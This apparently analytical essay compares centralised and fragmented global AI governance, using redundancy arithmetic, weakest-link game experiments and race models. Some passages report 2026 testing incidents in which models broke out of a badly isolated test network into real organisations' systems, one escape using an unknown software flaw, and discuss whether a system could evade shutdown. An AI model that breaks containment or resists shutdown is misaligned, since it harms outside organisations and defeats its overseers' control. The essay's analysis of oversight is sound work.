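The comparison with the internet also falls short because AI authorities can rarely replace one another the way two cables carrying the same message can. If the EU's AI Office lost its power to demand access to models, the OECD couldn't demand it instead. Kerry and colleagues also admit that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet after it was built, which is a poor precedent for a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible. Microsoft and Meta fund both of the think tanks behind the paper, and Google funds one of them. The think tanks say donors don't influence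 their findings, but a strict world agency would regulate these companies.

Kerry and colleagues hope that overlapping efforts will serve as "natural experiments", some of which will succeed and others fail. As the city climate networks showed, this works only if somebody measures the results. Frontier AI is also harder to experiment on because the same few developers supply most countries. A strict country and a lenient one may be using the same model, so comparing the harm in each would reveal little about their rules. Experiments are more useful for rules on chatbots in schools or hiring software, where each jurisdiction can observe its own results. Much of the early duplication wasn't experimental. By 2023 researchers had identified 200 sets of AI ethics principles, and comparisons of such documents found that they largely endorsed the same values.

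Huw Roberts and colleagues made a similar recommendation in *Global AI governance* (2024), but on grounds of political feasibility rather than reliability. They expected rivalry between states, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement over priorities to block an ambitious new body, so they proposed strengthening the existing regime complex.

In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues draw on the science of systems whose many parts react to each other. They warn that overly centralised models could suppress negative feedback, the reactions that push a system back when it starts to go wrong. Yet they also want governance with transnational authority that borders can't impede, and public research on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Their proposed observatory, which would assess risks and record incidents, could be either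 a single institution or a network of regional offices. Complexity is therefore a reason for adaptable governance, but it doesn't determine how many institutions there should be.

### How much does an extra overseer add?

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that government needs backups as much as an aircraft does, against administrative reformers of the time who treated overlap between agencies as waste. He had been on an airliner that made an emergency landing after a rudder fault, and the pilot told him afterwards that he had been able to compensate by using other features of the aircraft. Landau held that the American constitution provides government with backups by dividing power between branches and levels.

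Redundancy in this sense means several independent checks on the same actor, any one of which can catch a fault. If each of *n* overseers catches a fault with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If four overseers each independently catch a fault half the time, the probability that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so at least one catches it about 94 percent of the time. A single world regulator would have to catch about 94 percent of faults to do as well.

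That result requires the four to make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 30 percent of cases they all reach the same verdict, perhaps because they rely on the same test. In those cases, four overseers are no better than one. The chance of catching a fault becomes:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.94 ≈ 0.81

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they share a flaw. The table shows how such failures limit the benefit of adding overseers.

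| Number of overseers | Faults caught if all are independent | Faults caught if all share one verdict in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 68% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 85% |

If overseers share a verdict in 30 percent of cases, they cannot catch more than 85 percent of faults, however many overseers there are. Four overseers that share a verdict in only 10 percent of cases catch 89 percent. Once a few overseers exist, making them more independent can therefore catch more faults than adding new ones.

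The formula also holds only if any overseer who finds a fault can stop the model or persuade somebody who can. But if every overseer has a veto, more safe models will be wrongly rejected. If four independent overseers each mistakenly reject 10 percent of safe models, together they would block 34 percent. Letting any tester raise an alarm while one authority decides would reduce wrongful rejections, but that authority would then be a single point of failure.

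Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, objected in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. A backup adds complexity and can itself cause an accident. In 1966 a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel. People may also neglect a check because they assume somebody else is doing it, or take greater risks because they trust the backup. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA kept launching shuttles despite damage to the seals in their boosters, partly because each joint had a second seal.

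Neglect can cancel the whole benefit of having several overseers. If each of the four relies on the others and becomes careless, so that its chance of catching a fault falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and they still share a verdict in 30 percent of cases, together they catch only 47 percent of faults, slightly fewer than the 50 percent that one careful overseer would catch. Something similar could happen in AI if a government relied on a private tester's approval while the tester assumed that the government would check thoroughly itself.

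### Were the testers of 2026 independent?

The testing of leading American models seems to have plenty of redundancy, since their developers, private contractors, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute all test them. The British institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It has its own staff and answers to a different government, so it might notice something that American officials missed or preferred to overlook.

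In 2026, however, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington reversed the order after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied against it. On 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that developers could again give the institute early access. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

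The British institute can reach its own verdict on a model only if the US government lets it examine the model. One American decision can end British checks on several developers at once, so counting the two governments as fully independent overseers would overstate the system's reliability.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google also shared a contractor, the Tel Aviv security company Irregular, which tested how well their models could carry out cyberattacks. Semafor explains that developers switch off safeguards for such tests to measure what a model can do without them. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, but Irregular had left it connected to the internet, and some models broke into the systems of real organisations.

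| Developer | When the breaches became public | What its models did | How it learned of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Broke into three organisations | Reviewed 141,006 test runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a real website that had the same name as a fictional target | Irregular identified the incident |
| Meta | 5 August | Exploited a weakness in an outside company's service | Irregular told it |
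| Google | 18 September | Entered three companies' systems with a guessed password or credentials found online | Irregular told it in late July |

The main accounts disagree about how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, different models attacked the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

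Anthropic, however, found that each of its three incidents came from a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The evidence supports his objection. The four developers used the same contractor, which mistakenly left the internet connected, and several of the breaches also involved a fictional name that matched a real one. But at least two of Anthropic's incidents began in scenarios other than the one Irregular describes. In two of Google's three incidents, Gemini found login details in public code repositories, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*.

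Antena 3 also links Irregular to the Hugging Face break-in, apparently by mistake. ComplexDiscovery traces that incident to OpenAI's own test environment, and Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, notes that the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. The models in that incident overcame a barrier, whereas Irregular's tests lacked one. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that this difference affects the remedy, because four developers each losing control of a model would indicate a problem with what their models can do rather than with one careless supplier they all used.

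For containment, this was a common-cause failure, because one contractor's mistake exposed outsiders to models from four competing companies. The evidence on detection is less discouraging. Meta and Google depended on Irregular to report its own error, but Anthropic found its breaches by searching its own records. Irregular says it contained the problem after working with one customer, before the first public disclosure. One developer's attention therefore helped to protect the others, as the theory of redundancy predicts.

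Information reached the public more slowly. On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google already knew about its own case but considered an announcement unnecessary because the models had done no damage. Kerry and colleagues argue that more connections between centres speed up the spread of information, but the public waited seven weeks for the full list of the four companies, even though all of them had a direct connection to the same contractor.

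Britain's institute also had a failure that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of OpenAI's models. The institute published a technical report that named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times it detected them, and it promised an independent review. The Record contrasts this with Irregular's account, which gives no total. A divided system can produce a good example like this one, but other organisations were not required to follow it.

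A world agency could have required all the developers to report within days. It could also have made one rule about internet access during tests, though the right rule isn't obvious. Irregular has since cut the connection entirely, according to Semafor, but it argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. A world agency would probably run its tests in a few standard environments, so a similar mistake could affect every developer. To avoid that, it would need independent teams of its own, just as national authorities shouldn't all hire the same contractor.

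The number of testing organisations is therefore a poor measure of redundancy, because they may depend on the same computers, the same software or the same party's permission. Frontier Security, for example, used the British institute's benchmark software in a test that led to another incident, involving the Chinese model Kimi. The software may not have caused the incident, but a flaw in it could affect everyone who uses it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts ensure a tester who later discovers a faulty set-up can tell each customer whether it affected their results.

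### Have world bodies been slower and more brittle?

Trade negotiations are the usual example of how slow international agreement can be. According to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries needed 8 months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, needed 91 months to agree to cut them by 38 percent. The researchers expect a central AI regime to be especially slow to negotiate, because a few states have much more at stake in the technology than the rest, and companies know more about it than most governments.

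The comparison is a little unfair to the later talks, which also extended trade rules to services and intellectual property and created the World Trade Organization. The number of countries had also grown from 19 to 125, which raised the number of pairs from 171 to 7,750. That is about 45 times as many, yet the talks took only about 11 times as long. States might accept a slow start if the resulting institution could then update its rules quickly, but the WTO has not done so on a large scale, and its members never completed the round of talks they opened in Doha in 2001.

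The WTO did achieve coherence, though it took decades to bring the earlier trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones under a common body. Its rules became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching them, which Cihon and colleagues call a chilling effect. An institution with that much influence would appeal to anyone who wants AI rules to hold everywhere, but the environmental negotiators gave up tools they might have needed. If a world AI agency became as powerful, governments might hesitate to pass laws on AI and employment that could conflict with its rules.

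Treaties that are not coordinated can work against each other, as happened with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries promoted these gases as replacements for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But HFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 included them among the emissions that industrialised countries had to limit. The conflict lasted until 2016, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase HFCs down over several decades.

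AI could produce a similar conflict. The World AI Cooperation Organization intends to support open-source software, while a body concerned with dangerous capabilities might want to stop developers from publishing the most capable models. But the HFC case is only partly evidence against fragmentation. Governments had an urgent reason to replace the older chemicals, and a single environmental agency might have made the same choice in 1987. Governments eventually corrected it through a binding treaty that nearly every country had joined. The treaty gave them a place to negotiate and obligations to amend, which a collection of voluntary codes would not have done.

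The governments that negotiated the Paris Agreement accepted looser rules to gain members. They expected the US Senate to reject binding obligations, so they chose a system of national pledges and reviews that a president could join without the Senate's approval. This lightened every country's obligations to accommodate the United States, which later withdrew. Cihon and colleagues think this trade-off is particularly hard for a central institution, which needs both wide membership and strict rules to be worth having.

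A divided system lets states accept some commitments without accepting all of them. Cihon and colleagues mention the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership, which by some accounts helped climate policy by obtaining commitments from countries that Kyoto didn't bind, but those commitments were non-binding. Dividing AI governance hasn't removed this trade-off between broad participation and binding rules. The White House accord is broad but voluntary, while the EU's binding rules apply only to companies that operate in its market.

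Brittleness is a more serious objection to a world body than slowness. Cihon and colleagues fear that the public failure of a flagship AI institution would discredit later and better proposals, while a weak institution that survived might obstruct them. Their example is the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to change who could participate and how it made rules. They note that a divided system would fail as badly only if all its institutions broke down or stopped innovating at once.

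Like Landau's argument, that last claim assumes that the institutions are independent. It also assumes that they do the same job. If only one institution could stop a particular danger, its failure alone could be a disaster. Cihon and colleagues would reduce the risk of brittleness with sunset clauses, regular renegotiation and a structure that can expand in stages. They concluded that the outcome would depend on the design of the institution, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

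### Who pays for the duplication?

A central body saves money by sharing one secretariat and one set of meetings. Environmental governance lacks one, so governments must travel to separate negotiations under hundreds of agreements and report to many bodies, a problem lawyers call treaty congestion. Poor countries and charities suffer most, because a government or charity with one AI specialist can't follow the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and several standards committees at once. Coordination also becomes harder as the number of institutions grows, since 4 bodies have 6 pairs to keep in contact and 20 bodies have 190.

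Funding is easier to find than machine learning experts, and if every regulator needs its own experts, each may end up with too few. Suppose a single well-staffed agency would catch 80 percent of faults, while each of four agencies sharing its experts would catch 40 percent. If the four worked independently, they would together catch 87 percent, and dividing the experts would be worthwhile. If they relied on one shared verdict in 30 percent of cases and worked independently in the rest, they would catch only 73 percent, and keeping the experts together would be better.

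Testers also have little time before a release. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests that involves thousands of simulations. If three more overseers had to share that time, they would compete for the attention of the developer's engineers and might all do superficial work. Adding testers would require a longer period before release, which developers in a race have a commercial reason to resist.

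Sharing test results would save time and require fewer experts. But if ten governments accept one laboratory's report without checking it, all ten rely on a single test and share any mistake in it. Repeating every test would lose the savings from sharing. Governments could instead share expensive facilities and routine results, and have a second team use its own methods to repeat the few tests where a wrong answer could permit irreversible harm.

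## Which AI risks escape control when one jurisdiction is lax?

Several overseers who check the same developer can make up for each other's mistakes, but separate jurisdictions often can't, because each controls only the people and companies within its reach. If one country allows the release of a dangerous open-weight model, strict rules in neighboring countries won't keep the model out. Other risks stay mostly within the country that tolerates them, and some protective tasks need only one diligent country.

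### Three ways for efforts to combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the relevant distinction in 1983 with a story about an invented island called Anarchia. In the version retold in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013), the island lies low and a chain of connected dykes keeps out the sea. Each citizen decides how strong a dyke to build on their own land, but the whole island floods if the weakest dyke breaks, so any extra strength in the other dykes is wasted.

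Suppose that *n* jurisdictions make efforts *g*₁ to *gₙ* against some danger, and that *G* is the protection everyone gets. Hirshleifer compared three rules:

- **Sum:** *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*
- **Weakest link:** *G* = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *gₙ*)
- **Best shot:** *G* = max(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *gₙ*)

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts global problems along the same lines, according to Anomaly's (2009) review of the same name. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on countries' combined reductions, so the effort can succeed without Monaco. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because every country has to succeed. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem because one country's missile system would save everyone. That system still might not get built, because each country capable of building it would prefer that another pay for it.

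Many real cases are less extreme. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) finds that "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest effort matters most but extra effort elsewhere still helps, are common across borders. Defence against AI-assisted hacking is probably one of these, since a country with secure computers suffers less even if attackers operate freely from another.

The table sorts some AI risks, and one protective task, by these rules.

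| Risk or task | How efforts combine | Effect of one lax jurisdiction | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local misuse, such as biased hiring software | Hardly at all, since each place mostly protects itself | Harm to its own residents | Whether makers sell the same product elsewhere |
| AI-assisted fraud across borders | Sum | More fraud in total | How easily fraudsters move to the laxest country |
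| Release of a dangerous open-weight model | Weakest link | Exposure of everyone | How much the model adds to what people can already do |
| Loss of control of a frontier system | Weakest link, if one system could do worldwide harm | Possible exposure of everyone | Whether a system could evade shutdown, and whether others could contain it |
| Defensive research, such as finding software flaws | Best shot | Little, if another country does the work | Whether everyone puts the results to use |

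People disagree most about how to classify loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in showed that one developer's failure can affect an outside organisation before any release, but not that a system could resist a determined attempt to stop it. People who think defenders would contain such a system should treat the risk as closer to a sum, in which one lax country raises the danger but doesn't determine the outcome.

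In defensive research, one laboratory can find a flaw in widely used software on everyone's behalf, but each bank and hospital then has to install the repair. Many British financial firms were already struggling to keep up with repairs, so even excellent research can still leave a weak link.

### How likely is it that every jurisdiction succeeds?

For a weakest-link risk, protection holds only if every jurisdiction prevents the dangerous act. If jurisdiction *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, and the jurisdictions succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is:

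*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

If ten jurisdictions each succeed independently with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With three jurisdictions, it is about 0.86.

| Number of jurisdictions | Each succeeds 95% of the time | Each succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |

For ten jurisdictions to have a 95 percent chance of avoiding any failure, each would need about a 99.5 percent chance of success. If the figures describe one year, ten jurisdictions that each have a 95 percent chance of success have about an 8 percent chance of getting through five years without a failure.

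One lax jurisdiction can greatly reduce the chance that all of them control a risk. If nine jurisdictions each succeed 95 percent of the time and the tenth succeeds half the time, all independently, the chance that all ten succeed is 32 percent. Improving the nine to 99 percent raises that chance to 46 percent, while bringing the tenth up to 95 percent raises it to 60 percent. Careful governments may therefore gain more by helping the laxest jurisdiction than by tightening their own rules.

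A world regulator would improve these odds only if it raised the standard in the weakest jurisdictions or reduced the number of laboratories. Suppose each of the ten jurisdictions contains one laboratory, and a world regulator takes over all ten. If it also succeeds with each laboratory 95 percent of the time, independently, the chance that it succeeds with all ten is still 60 percent.

The 60 percent figure is based on independent failures, so it is too pessimistic if jurisdictions tend to fail in the same circumstances. The chance that all succeed would reach 95 percent if they only ever failed together. Shared flaws weaken redundant checks on the same developer, but they do less harm here because a single failure is already enough for disaster.

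### Failure without bad intentions

A jurisdiction or company can be the weak link without being reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only the common good, but where each member decides independently whether to take a step that affects everyone. Such a group will take the step too often, because the member who most underestimates the harm is the one who acts.

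Suppose publishing a certain model's parameters would do more harm than good, and ten well-meaning developers hold similar models. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of judging this correctly, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one publishes. If they agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 3 in a million. Real developers read the same research and share some errors, so the actual benefit of such an agreement would be smaller.

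Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. It doesn't require a world authority, since developers could consult one another or treat others' restraint as evidence against release.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the three philosophers concede that history doesn't support their principle of conformity. Conformity can also suppress a useful discovery or a justified warning. The objection is strongest where others can undo a mistaken act. It has less force for the publication of model parameters, because a developer that waits can still publish later but can't take the copies back once it has published.

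### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested how people behave under these rules, with encouraging early results. In theory, people should free ride least when the weakest link counts, because anyone who cuts their effort lowers their own protection too, and most on a best-shot task, where everyone can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed both predictions with players who moved in turn. When players chose simultaneously, they still made partial progress towards the ideal. But Cartwright and colleagues point out that these games had only two players.

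Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used larger groups. Each player chose a whole number *k* from 1 to 7, without talking to the others, and earned this amount in dollars, where *m* was the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen:

0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*k*

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Once a group had settled on 7, a player who dropped to 6 would earn $1.20, so the only reason to choose a low number was doubt that the others would choose high ones.

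That doubt was enough to ruin cooperation in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, where somebody chose 1 in every round after the third. By contrast, 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached 7. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) combines these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows the outcomes in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Somebody chose 1 |
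|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Weber also found a way to build a large group that cooperates. He started with two players and gradually added others until there were twelve. Several groups stayed above the minimum, and some kept to 7, when newcomers had seen the earlier results. Cooperation collapsed when they hadn't, as it did in every group that started with twelve. This favours an AI agreement that starts with a few states and admits others who can see its record, over one that begins only when nearly two hundred governments sign together.

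Nobody knows how much care with AI is enough, which adds to the difficulty. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, had groups of ten contribute tokens to prevent a loss of €15 each. Under their weakest-link rule, a group avoided the loss only if every member reached a threshold. When players knew the threshold was 15 tokens, nine groups out of ten succeeded. When it could be anything from 10 to 20, the average chance of success fell to 15 percent. Average contributions barely changed, but a few people gave little or nothing, and the others couldn't compensate. Uncertainty made no significant difference when only the group's total counted.

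Those players had first exchanged non-binding pledges. Without pledges, only 30 percent of groups reached the known threshold, and groups had an average 2 percent chance of reaching an uncertain one. Voluntary statements such as the Paris Declaration may therefore be more useful than their lack of penalties suggests. Research into what level of safeguards is enough could also help governments cooperate, by giving them a definite standard to agree on.

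### When laxity pays

These experiments leave out a large part of the problem. A player who made too little effort lost money along with everyone else, whereas a government that regulates AI developers loosely may attract investment or hope to overtake a rival.

Some governments are lax because regulation costs too much or because they feel little of the harm. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) models countries that each pay for their own effort but whose benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Identical countries reach the right level without an agreement. Countries that differ need one, but it fails unless some pay others to join. With the right payments, even an agreement that includes every country can be stable. Rich states could, for example, finance a poorer country's AI regulator, but covering that cost won't satisfy a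 government that expects lax rules to give it a technological lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that kind of rivalry. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

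Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε*/*n* to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

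If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. The table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Enmity and information | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | Chance of disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 1, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
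| *e* = 0.5, everyone knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an invented scale and on a race with one winner, so they aren't forecasts. The direction of each effect is more informative. In these cases, hostility and extra competitors make the race more dangerous. Knowing who is ahead does too, because a team that knows a rival is close cuts corners. This last finding concerns knowledge of rivals' capability. The model doesn't let rivals check each other's precautions, so the finding isn't an argument against allowing such checks.

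A lax state differs from the careless dyke builder on Anarchia, who saves some labour and risks a flood. In the model, a racing team that lowers its safety takes part of the prize from the others, who then have a reason to lower theirs.

Even without a race, strict rules can push activity elsewhere, as in the climate cases of leakage. In AI, users move fastest. Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass internet blocks increased.

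Developers can move their computing fairly easily by renting it abroad, which is how Chinese developers could get round American chip export controls. An established frontier company is harder to relocate because it needs its staff, power supply and investors, but a new project can more easily start in a lenient country.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents the most extreme version of the weakest-link worry. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes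 to luck.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

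1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups on their territory from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If individuals could cause mass destruction, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing, with constant surveillance, could prevent it. A single state that refused to police this way would endanger everyone, even if it refused out of respect for its citizens' privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. A technology could also tempt states to cause the destruction themselves, for example by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first, and he lists AI as a possible source of this temptation.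 Preventing that would require a global institution able to stop any state from acting on it.

The institution could be narrower than a world government. Bostrom asks only that it be able to resolve disputes in which failure would mean devastation, and it need not make states cooperate on anything else. He also concedes that one dominant superpower could in theory do this. His argument therefore requires reliability on a few matters, whoever provides it. Separate states could provide it too, but only if practically none of them ever failed.

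Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true. According to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. The urn metaphor is misleading in one respect, because governments and funders have some influence over which inventions arrive first and can pay for defences before the corresponding weapons exist.

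Stronger global control has dangers of its own, most of which Bostrom acknowledges. Constant surveillance would help despots suppress rebellion, and a captured world government would have no rivals. Stronger control reduces the overall danger only if the devastation it prevents is worse than the oppression it makes possible, and nobody can estimate either well.

Bostrom also discusses more limited protection, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone. Developers do something similar when they keep a powerful model closed, because governments then have only a few companies to watch instead of everyone with a computer.

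### How many jurisdictions matter?

The best reply to the weakest-link argument is that most jurisdictions can't train a frontier model. Training one takes enormous capital and huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of those chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A country without these chips can't train such a model, even if it has no regulator. If only the United States and China had to succeed, and each had an independent 95 percent chance, the chance of both succeeding would be about 90 percent.

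Events in 2026 partly support this reply. The Commerce Department could limit China's supply of advanced chips, but it approved large sales, and the rental loophole weakened the limits it kept. A few governments can use the supply chain to exclude a careless developer, but they might not do so.

Chip controls also do little once a developer publishes a model's weights, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about 3 months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight.

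These estimates summarise scores on many benchmarks, so the delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. But they fit Anthropic's claim that other public models could already find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments probably have months, not years, before a model that nobody can withdraw has it too.

The computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance is also falling. Researchers at Epoch and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The threshold in the FRONTIER Act is 10²⁶ operations. If that pace continued, a capability that now takes that much computing would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 1.6 × 10²⁴ after four, so a law with a fixed threshold would no longer cover it.

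The number of jurisdictions that matter for any one capability therefore grows. If three can host the necessary training at first, ten a few years later and thirty after that, the chance that all of them succeed falls from 86 percent to 60 and then 21 percent, unless their controls improve. The most capable models may still need scarce chips, so each new danger would begin in a few places and then spread.

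Chip concentration thus gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on what they do with it. A few months may be enough to repair the flaws that a new model can find in important software, but won't be enough if the model makes it easier to produce a pathogen with no vaccine.

### Can a large market set everyone's rules?

The rules of a large market can sometimes raise standards outside it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the home of the EU's main institutions. It works best when companies can't afford to leave the market and making a separate version for other markets would be expensive. Apple gave its new iPhones a USB-C port worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU requirement for a common charger, because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient.

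The EU's AI Act could affect frontier models sold outside the EU. It covers developers anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU, and some of its duties concern the model itself. A developer that tests a model thoroughly for European regulators has also tested the same model it sells in Brazil. Safety work done before or during training is also hard to confine to one market.

Other requirements are easier to confine to one jurisdiction. Apple kept several AI features out of the EU in 2024, citing the bloc's competition rules, and released them elsewhere. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the versions that could process images. In both cases, European rules reduced what Europeans could use without changing the product elsewhere. If regulators demanded expensive safeguards on a model's answers, a developer could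 likewise switch them on only for European customers.

Rules tied to market access also influence only those who want to sell in that market. A laboratory that trains a model for its own use, or for its government, loses no sales by ignoring the AI Act, and neither does someone who publishes a model anonymously. Exported rules therefore work best on ordinary commercial products and worst on secret or deliberately reckless projects, where one jurisdiction's lax rules would do the most damage.

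Governments can put pressure on such projects through suppliers instead of customers. American export rules already cover some foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology, so the rules reach countries whose developers sell nothing in the United States. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for applying trade pressure by treaty. According to Anomaly, once enough countries had joined, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply, which made staying outside more costly as membership grew. A similar agreement on AI could deny chips and cloud services to any country that hosted unsafe training runs. It would need the chip-producing states as members, and it would be much less effective if the excluded country could make good enough chips itself.

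## Can separate authorities react fast enough?

Control over chips may give governments a few months before a dangerous capability spreads, but that time helps only if they learn of the danger and act on it. Treaties take years to negotiate, so in an emergency governments must rely on the powers and contacts they already have. In 2026 OpenAI's agents caused two incidents that tested how well this works. In both, most of the delay came before any public authority had heard of the problem.

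### Where the time goes

A response has four stages. Somebody has to notice the problem (detection), tell those who can do something about it (notification) and choose what to do (decision), and the choice then has to take effect (enforcement). If these stages take *D*, *N*, *C* and *E* days, the response prevents lasting harm only if:

*D* + *N* + *C* + *E* < *T*

*T* is the time from the start of the danger until the harm becomes irreversible. It may be years for a biased hiring program, because its victims can still get compensation, but only minutes after a developer publishes an open-weight model.

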